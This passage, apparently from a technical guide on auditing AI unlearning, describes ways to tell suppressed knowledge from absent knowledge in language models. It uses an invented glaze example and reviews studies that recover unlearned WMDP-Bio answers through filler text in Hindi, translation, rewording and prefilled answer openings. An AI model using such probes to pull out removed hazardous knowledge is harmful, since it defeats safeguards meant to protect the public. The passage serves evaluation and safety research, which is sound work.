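Inconsistency doesn't establish that a model retained the knowledge. The third model in the table backed down from 59% of its refusals, even though RMU had greatly lowered its accuracy before the refusal training. The follow-up asked for a yes or no, so the model could take back its claim not to know without stating any facts. Backing down shows that the trained reply was shallow, but the evidence for retained knowledge is whether the model then answers correctly. A consistent claim not to know doesn't establish ignorance either, since ReVa trains for consistency. Even with ReVa, refusals fell from 63.98%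 to 25.49% over five rounds of questions.

The refusal rates also combine two of the four responses, because the researchers' automatic detector counted "I can't answer" and "I don't know" alike. The researchers trained the model to refuse by pairing the questions with ten policy-style replies, such as a statement that the model cannot discuss biological weapons. But we can't tell from the 63.41% refusal rate how often the model claimed not to know.

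### "I don't know" as an answer option

Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" to the multiple-choice questions as a fifth option, E. A version of Llama-3-8B unlearned with NPO chose E 71.01% of the time, and 71.12% of the time when they replaced the words with an unrelated sentence about liking the weather in California. The meaning of the option made no difference, so choosing "I don't know" was not an admission of ignorance. The model was either avoiding A to D or favoring the last position.

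In a further test, Gu and colleagues placed the extra option at random among the five positions. The NPO model then chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the unrelated sentence 17.65%, both close to the 20% expected from random choice. The original model chose them 9.87% and 3.69% of the time, so it was 2.7 times as likely to pick the sensible option. For the five unlearned models, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.2. A model that never learned the answer but understands the question should also prefer the sensible option, so a ratio near 1 suggests damage. However, they had no such model to confirm this.

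Ordinary models can also overuse such an option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), Ling, Liu and colleagues added "Unknown" as an answer to true/false logic questions. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the declined questions, the models got about 66% right.

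Someone looking for hidden knowledge could read too much into that 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that could solve about a third of the questions and guessed the rest would score about the same. Without the extra option, the models scored 79.4% on the full set. They had mostly declined questions they found harder, along with some they could have solved.

Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had little effect, and the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time. Those questions came from widely used exams on which the models mostly did well. The Arctic questions also had four possible answers, but some models abstained on more than a third of them. An evaluator therefore can't apply a normal abstention rate from easy questions to obscure ones.

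## The same fact in different question formats

A model that never learned what gives Tarrow blue its colour lacks the answer in every format, whether the question is multiple choice or a sentence to complete. Unlearning and refusal training use particular pieces of text, so they may suppress the answer in one format and leave it available in another. An evaluator can check for this difference by asking for the same fact in several formats.

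### Why suppression can depend on the format

Gradient ascent on the sentence "Tarrow blue gets its colour from copper" makes "copper" less likely to follow "Tarrow blue gets its colour from". It doesn't target the probability of the letter B, so the model may still connect Tarrow blue with copper and choose B in a multiple-choice question where B is copper. If refusal training uses only questions followed by "I don't know", the model may learn to decline questions about Tarrow but still complete a sentence about it. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, call this dependence on the training format "form-dependent bias".

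Facts that a model has read in several wordings may be especially hard to remove. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught small models invented biographies and then tried to remove some of the facts. Facts taught in three wordings were harder to remove than those taught in one. Most real knowledge appears in many wordings, but these models learned their facts in fine-tuning, and pretraining may work differently.

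### One fact in six formats

| Format | Question | Likely answer from a never-learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which metal gives Tarrow blue its colour: cobalt, copper, iron or manganese? | Cobalt |
| Cloze | "Tarrow blue gets its colour from...", with each metal scored separately | Cobalt |
| Yes or no | Does copper give Tarrow blue its colour? Does cobalt? | No, then yes |
| Free answer | What gives Tarrow blue its colour? | "Cobalt oxide" |
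| Reversed | Which Tarrow glaze gets its colour from copper? | A guess, perhaps "Tarrow green" |
| Intermediate step | What is the chemical symbol of the metal that colours Tarrow blue? | Co |

A model trained to avoid the word "copper" might say "iron" in free text but still choose B, or give the symbol Cu.

Yes-or-no questions should come in pairs like the one in the table, because a model that always says "no" gets exactly one of the two right. A failure on the intermediate-step question means little unless the model can give the symbol for copper when asked directly. Reversed questions are hard even for models that know the fact, because they often learn it in one direction and can't produce it in the other. Reversed questions can also be too easy if Tarrow blue is the only well-known Tarrow glaze.

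### Matching and correcting the questions

The evaluator lists the facts and writes a question about each one in every format, changing as little else as possible. Pan and Wang turn multiple-choice questions into open ones by deleting the options and keeping the question word for word. As with cloze scoring, the evaluator has to leave out questions that depend on the options.

Some formats are easier to guess than others, so each needs its own ignorant score $g_f$, which the evaluator can estimate from questions about made-up glazes in the same format. If the model scores $a_f$ on the real questions, the share of facts it appears to know is

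$$k_f=\frac{a_f-g_f}{1-g_f}$$

With a score of 65% and an ignorant score of 30%, $k_f$ is 50%. The formula assumes the model always answers correctly when it knows the fact. For a model that never learned the topic, $k_f$ should be near zero in every format, even if its raw scores differ widely. A clearly negative value means the model avoids right answers.

The raw gap between formats can mislead, because a model that lacks the knowledge can show a larger gap than one that has it. The strongly filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 11 points higher on multiple choice than on cloze, while the unfiltered model, which had learned the topic, scored 7 points higher. The answer options in multiple choice give clues that help even a model without the knowledge. The two tests also contain different questions, which may account for part of the gap.

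### Comparing item by item

Averages can hide suppression even after this correction. Suppose two models answer questions about 100 Tarrow facts, first as multiple choice and then as cloze, and the ignorant score is 35% in both formats:

| | Never-learned model | Suppressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 20 | 3 |
| Right only in multiple choice | 15 | 32 |
| Right only in cloze | 15 | 32 |
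| Wrong in both | 50 | 33 |
| **Total right in multiple choice** | 35 | 35 |
| **Total right in cloze** | 35 | 35 |

Both models score exactly what a model that never learned the facts would. But if success in one format were unrelated to success in the other, a model should get about 12 facts right in both (35% of 35). The never-learned model gets 20, because a sensible guess that works in one format usually works in the other. The suppressed model gets only three, which would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand tries. It gets 32 facts right only in multiple choice and another 32 right only in cloze. This could happen if the developer wrote part of the forget set as plain text and part as multiple-choice questions.

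### Results for unlearned models

Ye and colleagues made Llama-3-8B unlearn facts about 200 famous people and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Their plain questions and "spelled-out" ones, which the model must answer one character at a time, cover the same facts. So do their fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Plain question | Spelled out | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected |
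|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 15% | 49% | 20% | 31% |
| NPO | 47% | 17% | 53% | 20% | 30% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 19% | 34% | 6% | 9% |
| DPO | 49% | 12% | 27% | 4% | 7% |
| ROCR | 71% | 29% | 60% | 25% | 38% |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer refusing over giving its old answer. ROCR, the researchers' own method, edits one layer so that the model treats one person as another, such as Stephen King as Donald Trump.

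Ye and colleagues didn't correct the multiple-choice results for guessing. The last column does, by measuring the fall relative to the original model's margin above 25%, which assumes that each question had four options. This correction narrows the gap between fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice, but the gap is still 18 to 25 points for every method, including ROCR, which they designed to work in every format.

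Part of the pattern comes from general damage to the model. Refusal training lowered the probability of right answers to plain questions by 58% for the people it targeted, but also by 48% for people it was supposed to leave alone. In a second model, Mistral-7B, spelled-out answers fell by 80% for the targeted people and by 72% for the others after NPO. The evaluator therefore also needs to ask about unrelated subjects in every format.

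**True-or-false questions** gave the most extreme result in the study of scientific claims by Paul and colleagues. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, each with four formats, and applied gradient difference to one set. The model, OLMo-3-7B, then got these shares of the questions wrong:

| Format | Unlearned set | Second set, same claims | Claims from other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
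| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| True or false | 67.3% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Fill in the blank | 38.6% | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6% | 17.6% | 32.8% |

The model got 67.3% of the first set of true-or-false questions wrong, which is significantly worse than guessing, but made no mistakes on a second set about the same claims. It may still know the claims and have learned only to deny particular sentences. It may also just answer "false" more often than before, which could explain the results if the first set contained mostly true statements and the second mostly false ones. In a list of mistakes common to all five tested methods, the three true-or-false examples are all true statements that the models called false. Testing each claim with one true and one false statement would show which explanation is right.

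The assertion-and-reason questions ask whether two statements are true and whether one explains the other. The model often judged both statements correctly but denied that one explained the other. It also got nearly a third of these questions wrong on claims from other papers. Much of the 50.6% is therefore probably not specific to the unlearned claims.

The second set differed from the first mainly in wording, which doesn't always matter this much. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that rewording questions changed scores on forgotten facts by less than four points.

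**Reversed and indirect questions** expose more of what a model knows. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn 25 facts about the Challenger disaster. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. The reversed one asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and the indirect one asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened. Each question had 15 wordings, and a fact counted as known if the model revealed it in response to any of them.

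| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Reversed, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 0% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 24% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 96% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem. JensUn trains the model towards a refusal, as does JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed. The first three columns are for models trained to unlearn only direct questions. For the last column, training also included reversed questions and a wider range of material to preserve.

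The reversed scores are hard to interpret because all 25 questions have the same answer. A model with no knowledge of when the shuttle broke apart can still guess "Challenger" from the words "space shuttle". The indirect questions are better evidence because the model has to produce the fact itself. They revealed another 19 of the 25 facts in the RMU model, but only three each in the NPO, PDU and gradient difference models. RMU's suppression seems to depend on the name Challenger, which the indirect questions leave out.

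Broader training closed most of the gaps, but not RMU's. If a developer unlearns a topic in many formats, this test may therefore detect little, so consistent failure across formats is only moderate evidence that the model never learned the topic.

**The scoring method** can change the result even when the question stays the same. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* measured how easily researchers could get Zephyr-7B to give right answers under three scoring rules. The unlearning methods RMU and NPO made little difference when the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, but a large difference when it had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU made right answers about biology harder to obtain than in the original model, while NPO tended to make them easier. Evaluators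 should therefore report the results for each format and scoring rule separately.

These studies all compare unlearned models with the originals, and none includes a model that never learned the facts. The expectation that such a model would fail in every format therefore rests on the argument about training and on the near-chance cloze scores of filtered models.

### Ordinary inconsistency

Models also give inconsistent answers when nobody has tried to suppress their knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to get all four questions in a group right four times each, they averaged 86%. More than half of the questions involve images, which cause most of the errors, but on the text-only groups the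 nine best models still ranged from 83% to 97%. The exam includes only questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures probably overstate how often models answer ordinary questions incorrectly.

Failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had just one failed question out of four, so one wrong answer about Tarrow blue among several right ones is not unusual. About half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions where its answer varied between runs. Asking each question several times distinguishes these two cases.

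Kelly and colleagues' questions test simple skills more than stored facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide a closer control by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article, and as *known* only if the model also answered four open questions about it, two direct and two reversed. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first.

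These definitions exaggerate the difference. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task and question would appear to encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%.

Some of the failures were systematic, however. Models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to write the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. The best models had encoded nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but models had much more trouble recalling the obscure ones. An ordinary model can therefore recognise "copper" in a list but fail to produce it in free text, and unlearning might cause the same pattern.

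The evaluator can allow for this with a control set of harmless facts that are equally obscure and that the model recognises equally often in multiple choice. The useful quantity is how much larger the gap between formats is on the suspect topic:

$$D=(k_{\text{MC}}-k_{\text{free}})_{\text{topic}}-(k_{\text{MC}}-k_{\text{free}})_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose a model appears to know 50% of 200 Tarrow facts in multiple choice and 10% in free text. On 200 facts about other obscure glazes, the figures are 50% and 35%. The gaps are 40 and 15 points, so $D$ is 25 points, about three standard errors if the ignorant scores are accurate. Ordinary recall trouble would explain the 15 points but not the other 25. Missing knowledge doesn't explain those 25 points either, because a model that never learned the facts shouldn't recognise half of them in multiple choice.

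Both sets need the same reasoning settings. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. If the model reasoned only about the other glazes, that difference in settings alone could produce a large $D$.

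## Changes of wording and language

Suppression can vary with a question's wording or language as well as its format. An unlearned model's answer may depend on details unrelated to the fact, such as whether the question uses the word "Tarrow", resembles the questions in the forget set, or is in English.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* explains this by comparing unlearning to a backdoor, which is a hidden reaction, trained into a model, to a trigger word. Nearly every forget-set passage about Tarrow glazes contains "Tarrow", but hardly any retain-set passage does. RMU may therefore teach the model to scramble its activations whenever that word appears, whatever the sentence is about. The paper argues that NPO and related methods have a similar effect.

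### Testing for a cue

In a paired test, the evaluator keeps the meaning of a question fixed and changes only the suspected cue. Suppose Tarrow blue comes from the Ostrey kilns, which are also invented. The evaluator asks which metal colours Tarrow blue, then which metal colours the blue glaze from the Ostrey kilns, and does the same for 200 facts. If $b$ is the number of facts the model gets right only in the new wording and $c$ the number it gets right only in the old one, then

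$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

measures the difference in standard errors. A model that gets 60 facts right with the name and 96 with the description might have $b=50$ and $c=14$, so $z$ is 4.5, far too large for luck.

The description may make the questions easier to guess, so the evaluator should reword questions about made-up glazes in the same way and see whether those scores rise too. Trying many wordings also produces false positives. If 20 independent rewordings make no real difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level. The evaluator should therefore use new questions to retest any wording that seems to work.

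The reverse of this test puts the suspect word into a harmless question. For example, the evaluator asks what Ms Tarrow pays for three pots at four pounds each, and asks the same question about Ms Farrow. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports that a single forget-set token in a harmless question can make unlearned models misbehave. A model that never learned about the glazes should treat Tarrow like any other surname, so if it gets 180 of 200 such questions right with "Farrow", it should get about 180 right with "Tarrow".

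A drop to 150 would show that something reacts to the word, but not that the model ever learned about the glazes, because refusal training or a separate program that screens prompts could also cause it. Only the paired test can provide evidence of the knowledge itself. A developer can also weaken the reaction to stray forget-set words. The same paper proposes doing this by adding small random noise to the model's activations on retain-set text during unlearning.

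### Rewording WMDP-Bio

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrite each question as a conversation, as a poem, without technical terms, or with some terms replaced by letters such as X and Y. They also translated the questions and, in another test, put unrelated filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before them. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by the most probable answer letter. The last column gives scores on a 100-question version of MMLU.

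| Method | Original wording | Hindi filler | Best of ten changes | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| Circuit breaking | 32.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0% | 27.7% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
| Gradient difference | 27.4% | 24.8% | 28.8% | 45.6% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
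| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| RepNoise | 25.3% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 37.2% |

For seven of the methods, even the best of ten changes added less than four points, little more than luck might produce. The exception was ELM (erasure of language memory). ELM had lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%, and Hindi filler raised it to 57.3%. The same filler raised the scores of all five ELM models that Jang and colleagues tested to between 47% and 59%.

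English and Latin filler raised the Zephyr ELM model's score only to about 40%. The filtered Deep Ignorance models scored the same on the full test, so the model may only have regained its ability to guess. The 57.3% score with Hindi filler is harder to explain by guessing, since always choosing the longest option gets 46%. The model scored only 29% when the questions themselves were translated into Hindi, so the filler seems to disrupt the suppression rather than give the model access to facts it holds only in Hindi. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way Hindi text splits into tokens may be responsible, but they didn't test this.

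Removing technical terms from the questions made almost no difference. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that such terms trigger suppression, because the rewriting instructions didn't cover the answer options, which probably still contained technical terms. A proper test would have to reword the options too.

Only about 40% of the Zephyr RMU model's answers had a valid format (one of the letters A to D), and about 40% of those were right. When the answer was invalid, the most probable of the four letters was right 25% of the time, which is exactly chance. Jang and colleagues take the higher accuracy on valid answers as evidence that unlearning suppresses output more than it removes knowledge.

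That accuracy is weak evidence, though, because the filtered models also scored about 40% without having learned the topic. The questions the model could still answer after RMU may also be the ones least like the forget set. The invalid answers are better evidence of suppression, because the same model gave a valid letter on 95% of general-knowledge questions, and a gap in its training data wouldn't explain why it stopped doing so in biology.

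A score that stays flat under rewording can't establish that knowledge was removed, though Jang and colleagues describe RMU and TAR as removing it more robustly than ELM. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) trained an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct further on ordinary web text, and its WMDP-Bio score returned to 72.0%, slightly above the original model's 71.0%. In the table, seven of eight methods would have produced flat scores in a rewording test. If suppressed models in general do so that often, and models that never learned the material always do, a flat result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.88 for suppression, which is almost no evidence against it.

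### Claims of a tenfold recovery

Doshi and Cooper Stickland had earlier reported much larger effects of prompting. They tested RMU and LLMU, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, and found that simple changes to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. In one case, translating the questions into Farsi raised accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP by 1,750%, from 1.0% to 17.8%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

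Scores can be this low because the researchers counted answers without a valid letter as wrong. They also reported accuracy on the valid answers alone. Dividing the overall accuracy by this second figure gives the share of questions that received a valid answer. The last column below credits each invalid answer with a 25% chance of being right, as Jang and colleagues do. All four rows are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after LLMU.

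| Questions | Right overall | Valid answers | Right among valid answers | Right, with credit for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, original | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% | 27% |
| Biology, in Hindi | 37.4% | 77% | 48.6% | 43% |
| Cybersecurity, original | 1.0% | 2% | 51.4% | 26% |
| Cybersecurity, in Farsi | 17.8% | 38% | 46.8% | 33% |

In both subjects, translation made the model name a letter much more often, but accuracy on the valid answers fell. With credit for guessing, the seventeenfold rise in cybersecurity becomes a rise of about eight points. The biology result is stronger, but 43% is only slightly above the filtered models' scores. The researchers also made large percentage increases likely by choosing versions that scored below 20% before any change of prompt. A model can easily score that low by giving invalid answers.

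Their largest gains on some other tests came from adding worked examples to the prompt, not from rewording it. Whenever the prompt changes, an evaluator should report the share of valid answers separately from the accuracy of those answers.

### Templates and opening words

Unlearning can suppress the form of an answer more than the fact it contains. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied this with TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name. A typical answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City" and ends with the name. The researchers called the standard phrasing the template and the name the keyword, and computed

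$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the tokens in that part. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the template was becoming improbable faster than the name. This makes sense because the forget set repeats similar phrasing in many answers, whereas each name belongs to one author.

If the model has mainly lost the template, supplying it should bring back the name. Yoon and colleagues gave an unlearned Llama-2-7B the question and the opening of the answer, up to the word "is". The model produced the right name about 90% of the time, even at stages of unlearning when it could no longer do so from the question alone. The opening only repeated what was in the question, so it gave no hint of the name. The 90% is a rough figure because the forget set had only ten authors, but a model that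 had never learned their names would have almost no chance of guessing even one.

An outsider can try this if the service lets users write the start of the model's answer. Facts with many possible answers, such as names and dates, work best because they are hard to guess. A model that never learned the fact would complete "The metal that gives Tarrow blue its colour is" with a guess, and there are few enough metals that the guess could be right.

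Retraining gave a similar result. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training the model on other facts about the forgotten authors did not bring back their names, but training it to name different authors, with questions phrased the same way, quickly brought them back.

Developers can prevent this effect fairly easily. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in varied ways before unlearning. When given the opening of the answer, the model still gave 30% of the names after 25 steps, but none at later stages. Varied phrasing also did less damage to answers about other authors. Developers therefore have good reason to use it, so failing to recover a fact this way is only weak evidence that the model never learned it.

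### Unlearning in one language

A developer who unlearns a topic in English may leave it available in Chinese. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and taught the biographies to Qwen2.5-7B in all five languages. They then trained it to prefer "I don't know" to its old answers about 1% of the authors, using questions in one or more of the languages. A separate model scored how closely each answer matched the true one in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores after unlearning come from subtracting the average drops they report:

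| Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | 7 | 92 | 50 | 78 | 43 |
| Chinese | 84 | 10 | 82 | 79 | 79 |
| German | 56 | 92 | 11 | 76 | 64 |
| Russian | 82 | 93 | 82 | 12 | 81 |
| Turkish | 63 | 95 | 65 | 86 | 5 |
| English, German and Turkish | 1 | 42 | 1 | 34 | 3 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unlearning in English removed about half of the German and Turkish answers but hardly any of the Chinese ones. Xiang and colleagues found that transfer tends to be strongest between languages that share both a script and a family, though Turkish shares only its script with English. Some of the drops varied widely between the five sets of authors, with margins of error up to 14 points for a single language. In one run with Gemma-2-9B, unlearning in English again lowered the Chinese score least, from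 90 to 79, while the Turkish score fell from 82 to 6. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that unlearning mostly affects the language it is done in, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French.

A gap between languages is normal, however, if the model learned a fact in only one of them. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the biographies only in English, and before any unlearning it scored 93 in English but between 10 and 15 in the other languages. Part of the difficulty was writing the answer in another language, since the score rose by 61 points when they asked in German but told the model to answer in English. An evaluator should therefore vary the language of the question and the language of the answer separately.

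Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, did this across 174 combinations of language and script, and compared each unlearned model with one that had never learned the facts. They measured how much an unlearning method removed as

$$\text{removal}=\frac{p_{\text{taught}}-p_{\text{unlearned}}}{p_{\text{taught}}-p_{\text{never taught}}}$$

where each $p$ is the average probability of the right answer. A value of 100% means that the model has returned to the never-taught level. With RMU, removal was 100.2% in the language used for teaching and unlearning, 91.1% when only the question was in another language, and 63.5% when the answer was too. Only 18% of the other languages reached 90%.

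With gradient difference, the average for questions and answers in other languages was 110.5%, so the right answers became less probable than in a model that never learned them. These percentages exaggerate the size of the change, because teaching a fact in one language had raised its probability by 0.82 in that language but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another.

Even a change of script can affect how likely a model is to give the right answer. In one example, Skow and colleagues had made a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in that alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script. Missing knowledge can't easily explain the difference, because the words are identical, although the model may read one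 script better than the other. Comparable questions on harmless subjects, asked in both scripts, would show how much of the gap exists without unlearning.

A developer can close these gaps by unlearning in many languages at once, as the last row of the table shows, so finding no difference between languages is not strong evidence that the knowledge is absent. Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in many languages did more damage to the model's knowledge of other facts and to its writing in several languages, so a developer may unlearn in only a few.

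### What a filter can miss

Data filters also depend on wording. A keyword list like the one O'Brien and colleagues used lets through any document with too few listed terms, so a document that mentions only "the blue glaze from the Ostrey kilns" could pass a filter for "Tarrow". A model trained on that document would fail when asked about Tarrow blue and succeed when asked about the Ostrey glaze, as would a model whose suppression depends on the name.

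A model may answer a question about "the blue glaze from the Ostrey kilns" but fail when the same glaze is called "Tarrow blue". Filtering of its training data may have kept it from learning that the two are the same, or the name "Tarrow" may trigger suppression. The evaluator can test this by putting both descriptions in one question, such as "Which metal colours Tarrow blue, the blue glaze from the Ostrey kilns?" If the model only lacked the link between them, it should now answer copper. If the name triggers suppression, it should still fail. A correct answer is weaker evidence than a failure, because the added description may have overcome weak suppression.

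Word lists also have to cover each language separately. For a German model, *From Data to Device* (2026) used both a German and an English list to filter out profanity. *WanJuanSiLu* (2025), a collection of web text in less common languages, built its own multilingual filter for sensitive words. An English list would still catch some foreign-language documents about biology, since Latin species names are the same in many languages, but it could miss many others.

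A model trained on the remaining documents might know about Tarrow blue in Chinese and not in English, even though nobody had suppressed anything. Xiang and colleagues' model that learned the biographies only in Chinese shows what this could look like, with a score of 82 in Chinese and between 4 and 14 in the other languages. The following differences should help to distinguish such a model from one unlearned in English:

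| What to compare | The filter covered only English | The developer unlearned in English |
|---|---|---|
| English answers about Tarrow and about made-up glazes | Similar scores and similar kinds of mistakes | Lower scores, refusals or garbled text for Tarrow |
| Languages in which the model knows the facts | Those with the most text about Tarrow | Often those least like English |
| Facts that only English documents report | Unknown in every language | Some known in Chinese |
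| Chinese questions with the English name added | Little change | Possibly lower scores |

These predictions come from how the two procedures work. No experiment has compared them directly, and the languages in the second row may overlap. For example, German probably has more text than Turkish about most scientific subjects, so an evaluator should first check how the model's knowledge of similar harmless subjects varies by language.

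The third row could provide the strongest evidence. If only English documents say that Tarrow blue needs a second firing, and the model reliably gives such details in Chinese, it must have learned them from English text. Its failure to give them in English is then probably suppression. But the test will often be inconclusive, because facts learned in English may not carry over to Chinese.

How well facts carry over from one language to another depends on the model. After learning the biographies only in English, Qwen scored 11 on German questions and Gemma scored 86. Gemma also scored 53 on English questions after learning the biographies only in German. If a filter had removed the English documents on a topic but missed the German ones, a model like Gemma should therefore still know at least some of the topic in English. Such a filter is a poor explanation if the model knows the topic only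 in German. The evaluator can estimate how well facts carry over from German to English in a commercial model by asking in English about harmless local facts that only German sources report. If the model can give half of those but none of the equally obscure Tarrow facts that it gives in German, suppression in English becomes the more likely explanation.

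## What the model knows about neighbouring facts

An evaluator can also test a model on facts related to the one that seems to be missing. If the model doesn't answer that copper colours Tarrow blue, for example, the evaluator can ask how copper behaves in other alkaline glazes, or who ran the Ostrey kilns. The model's *knowledge profile* is a plot of its accuracy against how closely each fact relates to the removed topic.

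A filter drops whole documents, so the model should also fail questions about harmless facts that appeared mainly in those documents. It should still answer questions about facts that appear in many other documents. Unlearning may leave a narrower gap, because the developer chooses the text to train against, but it may also make the model fail questions about harmless facts that share words with that text. After refusal training, the model should answer normally unless a question resembles the requests it was trained to decline.

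Several groups have measured how unlearning a topic damages knowledge of neighbouring facts, and two have measured how filtering a topic out of the training data affects knowledge of related subjects. None of these studies gave filtered and unlearned models the same questions at increasing distances from the topic, so the contrast between their profiles is still conjecture. The profile of refusal-trained models is also a prediction, based on how that training works.

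### Measuring a profile

The evaluator first needs a definition of distance. For filtering, the most useful one is how many documents a neighbouring fact shares with the removed topic. If $n$ documents mention the neighbouring fact and a share $s$ of them also discuss the topic, a filter that catches every document on the topic leaves

$$n_{\text{left}}=n(1-s)$$

If documents that discuss Tarrow glazes are removed from the training data, a fact that appears in 500 documents, 20% of which discuss the glazes, still appears in 400. But if a fact appears in only 30 documents and 90% of them discuss the glazes, three remain, and the model may never learn it. An outsider can't see the training data but can estimate the number of documents containing a fact ($n$) and the share of them that discuss the glazes ($s$) by searching a public collection of web text.

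For unlearning, shared names and technical terms matter more, since the model may react to them. A third definition counts as neighbours whatever someone must know to understand the fact and whatever follows from it. The definitions can disagree about which facts are neighbours. If there is also a village called Tarrow, the name of its river and the facts about the glaze are linked by the word "Tarrow" but rarely appear in the same documents.

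In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) automated the process. Claude Sonnet 4 named the topic of each WMDP-Bio question, which gave 584 topics. A search system then ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic, and Claude wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, for a total of 352,961 different questions. Such rankings can go wrong when a word has several meanings. For example, the nearest neighbours of Agent Orange, the herbicide, included an album of that name and the blood orange.

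When human workers saw one close and one distant article, they picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time, but they did no better than chance when both were distant. It is therefore safer to sort articles into a few wide bands of closeness than to place them on a fine scale.

The evaluator writes equally difficult questions for each band and estimates each band's ignorant score separately. The same questions then go to untreated models of similar general ability. If $k$ is the share of facts a model appears to know after the correction for guessing, the loss at distance $x$ is

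$$L(x)=k_{\text{untreated}}(x)-k_{\text{suspect}}(x)$$

Rinberg and colleagues use plain accuracy and compare each unlearned model with its original version. An outsider usually can't make that comparison. Models from different developers know different things, so the evaluator should also draw a profile around a harmless topic of similar obscurity. This shows how much $L$ varies when nobody has removed anything.

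### An example with four bands

Suppose that an evaluator writes 200 four-option questions for each of four bands and lets the models decline. The ignorant score is 30% in every band. The unlearned model's developer used a forget set of questions and answers about Tarrow recipes. The table shows the share of right answers, all invented:

| Questions about | Documents shared with Tarrow recipes | Untreated | Filtered | Unlearned | Refusal-trained |
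|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrow recipes | 100% | 80% | 32% | 27% | 3% (declines 96%) |
| The Ostrey kilns, without the name Tarrow | 90% | 78% | 38% | 71% | 76% |
| The village of Tarrow | 5% | 79% | 76% | 45% | 10% (declines 88%) |
| Alkaline glazes in general | 1% | 85% | 84% | 82% | 84% |

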